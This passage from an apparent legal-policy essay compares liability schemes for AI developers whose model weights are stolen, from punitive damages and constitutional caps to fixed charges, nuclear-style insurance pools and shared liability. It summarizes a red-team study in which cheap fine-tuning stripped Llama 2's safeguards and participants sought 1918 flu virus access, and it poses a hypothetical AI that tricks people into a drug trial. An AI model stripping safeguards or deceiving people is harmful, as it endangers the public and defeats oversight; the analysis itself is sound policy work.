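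Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but the arithmetic doesn't support this for a company of that size. Even if courts treated anything less as negligent, paying $200 million would make sense only for a developer with more than $30 billion to lose. Under strict liability the figure is $37.5 billion, so negligence provides only a modestly stronger incentive. The leading developers are worth more than either amount, though he also considers disasters that cost trillions.

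### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil (2024) favors strict liability, but he agrees that compensation can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned out much worse.

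He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred people harmed, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The same method could apply to stolen weights. Suppose the gang's attacks injure 40 patients, who each prove $500,000 of harm. Experts persuade the jury that the developer's poor security also created a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone would use the model to cause $500 billion of damage to power grids. The expected damage from that risk is $500 million. Split equally among the 40 patients, that would give each $12.5 million in punitive damages.

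Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $500 million in this example. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensation for all the harm the developer can pay for. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if halving the expected injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the risk by 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries. Theft fits this part of the formula well because security that halves the chance of a theft also halves the expected harm of every kind the thief could do, so the last fraction is 1 for every victim.

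The formula works less well in a theft case because Weil assumes that the developer will withdraw a model once it has hurt someone, which makes the total harm fairly easy to estimate. Nobody can withdraw a stolen copy, so the gang may injure more patients after the first 40 have collected the whole $500 million.

The other weakness is that many careless developers will never face such a lawsuit. If the chance of a lawsuit was only 25%, the developer's expected payment was $125 million, a quarter of the risk it created. The formula can correct for this if C_T is the harm expected in advance, which is 25% of $20 million, or $5 million. The total award then rises to $2 billion. But Weil says estimating C_T mostly means working out how much harm the system actually did, which gives the lower award.

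N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that safety testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate the chance that the model is capable of each one and the chance that it would then happen. The jury would have to ignore hindsight and use an estimate that a reasonable person could have made when the developer was careless. Experts might honestly disagree about whether the chance of the attack on power grids was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, so the award could be anything from $50 million to $5 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, usually with less information than a jury has after something has gone wrong.

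### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

Existing law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so ordinary carelessness with model weights doesn't qualify. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also acknowledges that no court has based them on a disaster that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules. But the Constitution forbids grossly excessive punishment, even under a new statute.

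In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had also been awarded $4,000 in compensation because BMW repainted his new car without telling him. The Court told judges to consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. The comparison with civil penalties would help an AI developer, because California's maximum penalty for a developer that breaks its own safety framework is $1 million per violation.

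The Court was stricter in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims over a fatal crash for $50,000 and assured its customers, the Campbells, that their assets were safe. After the Campbells lost at trial, State Farm at first refused to pay the full judgment. The Utah courts awarded the Campbells $1 million for their distress and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount.

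| Punitive damages in total | Weil's drug trial | The 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of the risk | $2 billion | $500 million |
| Nine times the compensation | $90 million | $180 million |
| Equal to the compensation | $10 million | $20 million |

The patients have one advantage over the Campbells, because courts treat causing physical injury as worse than causing only financial loss. Even so, an award of nine times their compensation would cover little more than a third of the risk.

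*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is an even greater obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, since the company cannot defend itself against their claims. A jury may consider the danger to the public when it decides how badly the company behaved. But when judges compare the award with the "potential harm," they count only the harm the plaintiff might have suffered.

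Almost all of Weil's $2 billion represents possible harm to strangers. He could argue that a charge for creating a risk differs from punishment for injuries to particular people, but the Court's definition of potential harm makes that argument difficult. The limits are not completely rigid, since a $79.5 million award that was 97 times the compensation stood after Oregon's highest court upheld it again in 2008.

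Weil's proposal also allows punitive damages only if someone first wins a case. In the earlier example of 400 attacks, none of the victims could prove that the theft had probably caused their loss, so no court could add punitive damages. If the spies never shared the weights, there might be no victims who could sue. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers expect smaller disasters to be rare. He also worries that developers might prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large risks.

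Punitive damages might give a winning plaintiff far more than the injury cost them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers a law that would put part of these damages into an AI safety fund. Oregon already takes 70% of most punitive awards for public purposes.

### A fixed charge for each theft

The schemes compared here need less proof of harm than Weil's, or spread its cost more widely.

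| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | A theft | A legislature or agency | The government, or a fund for victims |
| Liability above a threshold | Harm above a set amount | Insurers in advance, courts afterward | Victims of the catastrophe |
| Price-Anderson Act | A nuclear accident | Insurers and Congress | Victims, up to a limit |
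| Shared residual liability | Damages that one developer can't pay | Courts set the total, and a formula divides it | Victims who have won |

Under a fixed charge, a developer would owe a sum set by law whenever someone stole its weights, even if nobody could show that the thief had used them. Nobody appears to have proposed such a charge in detail. To scale it to the model's abilities, a legislature could charge $50 million for each month of the model's lead over open-weight models at hacking. In our scenario, the lead is eight months, so the developer would owe $400 million.

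A fixed charge is also more likely than Weil's damages to survive a constitutional challenge, because the developer knows the amount in advance. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld payments of $75 each to two passengers whom a railroad had overcharged by 66 cents apiece. Each payment was more than 110 times the overcharge, but it fell within a range set by statute.

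Setting the charge too low would lead developers to buy too little security. Suppose an upgrade costs $6 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 4% to 2%. If the charge for a theft is $400 million, the upgrade saves the developer an expected $8 million a year, so it is worth buying. If the charge is $200 million, the expected saving is only $4 million, and the developer would skip the upgrade even if a theft would cost the public $750 million.

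Setting the charge too high would give developers a reason to hide thefts. If a developer thinks a hidden theft has a 30% chance of being discovered, the total penalty for hiding it must exceed $1.33 billion to make reporting cheaper. A high charge could also bankrupt a small developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. Weil doubts that developers can protect their weights from foreign governments' hackers, and suggests that the government should help them directly with security.

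The government could collect the charge monthly until an equivalent open-weight model appeared, so it would not have to predict when that would happen. But the developer could end the payments by publishing a comparable model itself, which would give every other gang the same tool. The law would therefore have to ignore models that the developer had published or paid for.

Weil objects more broadly to taxing AI risk, because the danger from a particular decision at an AI company is much harder to measure than the damage from carbon emissions. A carbon tax works because a ton of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it. A charge on theft avoids part of the measurement problem, since a theft is a distinct event and testers can compare the stolen model with open ones, but they still can't say how likely the thief is to use it.

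### Liability above a threshold

An early proposal came from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and use Meta's Llama 2, a now outdated model, to find out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. Extra training had removed the safeguards from one version of the model for about $200, compared with the roughly $5 million it cost to train the original. Nobody worked out a complete plan, although one participant came close. The experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show how much the model had helped.

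Under the proposal, developers would pay for catastrophes that follow when they publish their weights or fail to keep them secure, no matter who causes the damage. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by the number of casualties, the economic damage or both. A developer would be liable only if there had been evidence of the risk beforehand. Developers would also have to carry insurance, and would face severe criminal penalties if they didn't.

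Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to connect the catastrophe to the model. The amount owed would also depend on how the law words the threshold. If the threshold is $1 billion and the gang's 400 attacks cost $2 billion, the developer might owe the full $2 billion, only the $1 billion above the threshold, or nothing if each attack counts as a separate event. A low threshold would include ordinary ransomware campaigns, while a high one would leave victims of those campaigns to rely on existing law.

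Insurers would set the price developers pay before any harm occurs. An insurer that covers $10 billion of damage and puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% has to charge at least $20 million a year. If the true chance is 1%, the premium should be $100 million, so the developer pays a fifth of what it should and the insurer may be unable to pay the claim. If the insurer overestimates the risk, a careful developer may be unable to afford insurance and would have to stop work or break the law.

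Similar ideas have appeared since. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested that Congress consider either strict liability for malicious use of stolen models or a duty to secure model weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill for US states that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. For published weights, liability for foreseeable catastrophes would last five years. The bill also declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which would settle a question that courts have been reluctant to answer. But a developer with $5 billion in assets could still pay only $5 billion of a $200 billion judgment.

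### The Price-Anderson Act

A fund that many companies pay into can pay victims more than any one company could. When the US government first tried to interest private companies in nuclear power, most electricity companies stayed away because they couldn't get affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and insurers formed a joint pool to cover reactors.

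*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the costs of a nuclear accident are divided. Insurers cover about the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more through payments that every reactor owner must make after a serious accident at any plant. The paper says the government covers the rest, but the Price-Anderson Act only commits Congress to consider further compensation and sets no money aside.

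*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the act limits the industry's liability but not the harm an accident could do. A fund of $13.5 billion would pay less than 7 cents on the dollar after a $200 billion disaster, though that is still better than 2.5 cents. No accident has tested the system at that scale. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the other reactor owners have never had to contribute.

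*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers seem to price the risk of each reactor well, but they cover only the first $500 million. They would probably find stolen models harder to price, because reactors resemble one another and have decades of records, while no insurer has paid a claim for stolen frontier weights. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes about what counts as an AI incident.

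*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for AI, in which the developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, regardless of fault, up to a limit. It defends the limit by arguing that insolvency already restricts what a company can pay. That is true of Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion, but a $13.5 billion limit would greatly reduce what a developer worth $300 billion could have to pay.

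Weil opposes using the Price-Anderson model for AI. He argues that the act can concentrate on compensating victims because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to make every powerful AI model safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes. His argument is weaker for theft than for a model that misbehaves on its own, since engineers already know many ways to protect weights and an inspector can check whether a developer uses them.

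### Making rival developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full damages for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. US states already do something similar when an insurance company fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, using figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

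Suppose a theft causes $20 billion of harm and the careless developer can pay only $5 billion. Three rivals with 50%, 30% and 20% of the industry's remaining risk would owe $7.5 billion, $4.5 billion and $3 billion. Friedman hopes this prospect would make developers watch each other and agree on common safety standards. But if the harm were $200 billion, the three would owe $195 billion between them, and one careless developer might bankrupt the others.

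A developer might take more risks if it knows that its rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the careless developer has run out of money. But he notes that the developer's collapse might set back safety research or let a foreign competitor buy its assets. The law could instead let the developer survive and repay its rivals over time.

His formula would be a poor guide to the risk of theft, because computing power, model size and revenue don't measure how well a developer guards its weights. A large developer with excellent security could owe more than a small one with almost none. Counting security too would give developers a reason to improve it, but somebody would have to inspect them. An independent auditor could do it without learning anything useful to a competitor. Rivals are a bad choice, since a developer can't safely show them where its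 defenses are weak.

Friedman's scheme also depends on ordinary negligence or strict liability law, because the other developers owe nothing until a court has found the careless developer liable. If all 400 of the gang's victims lose their lawsuits, the other developers have no unpaid judgment to share.
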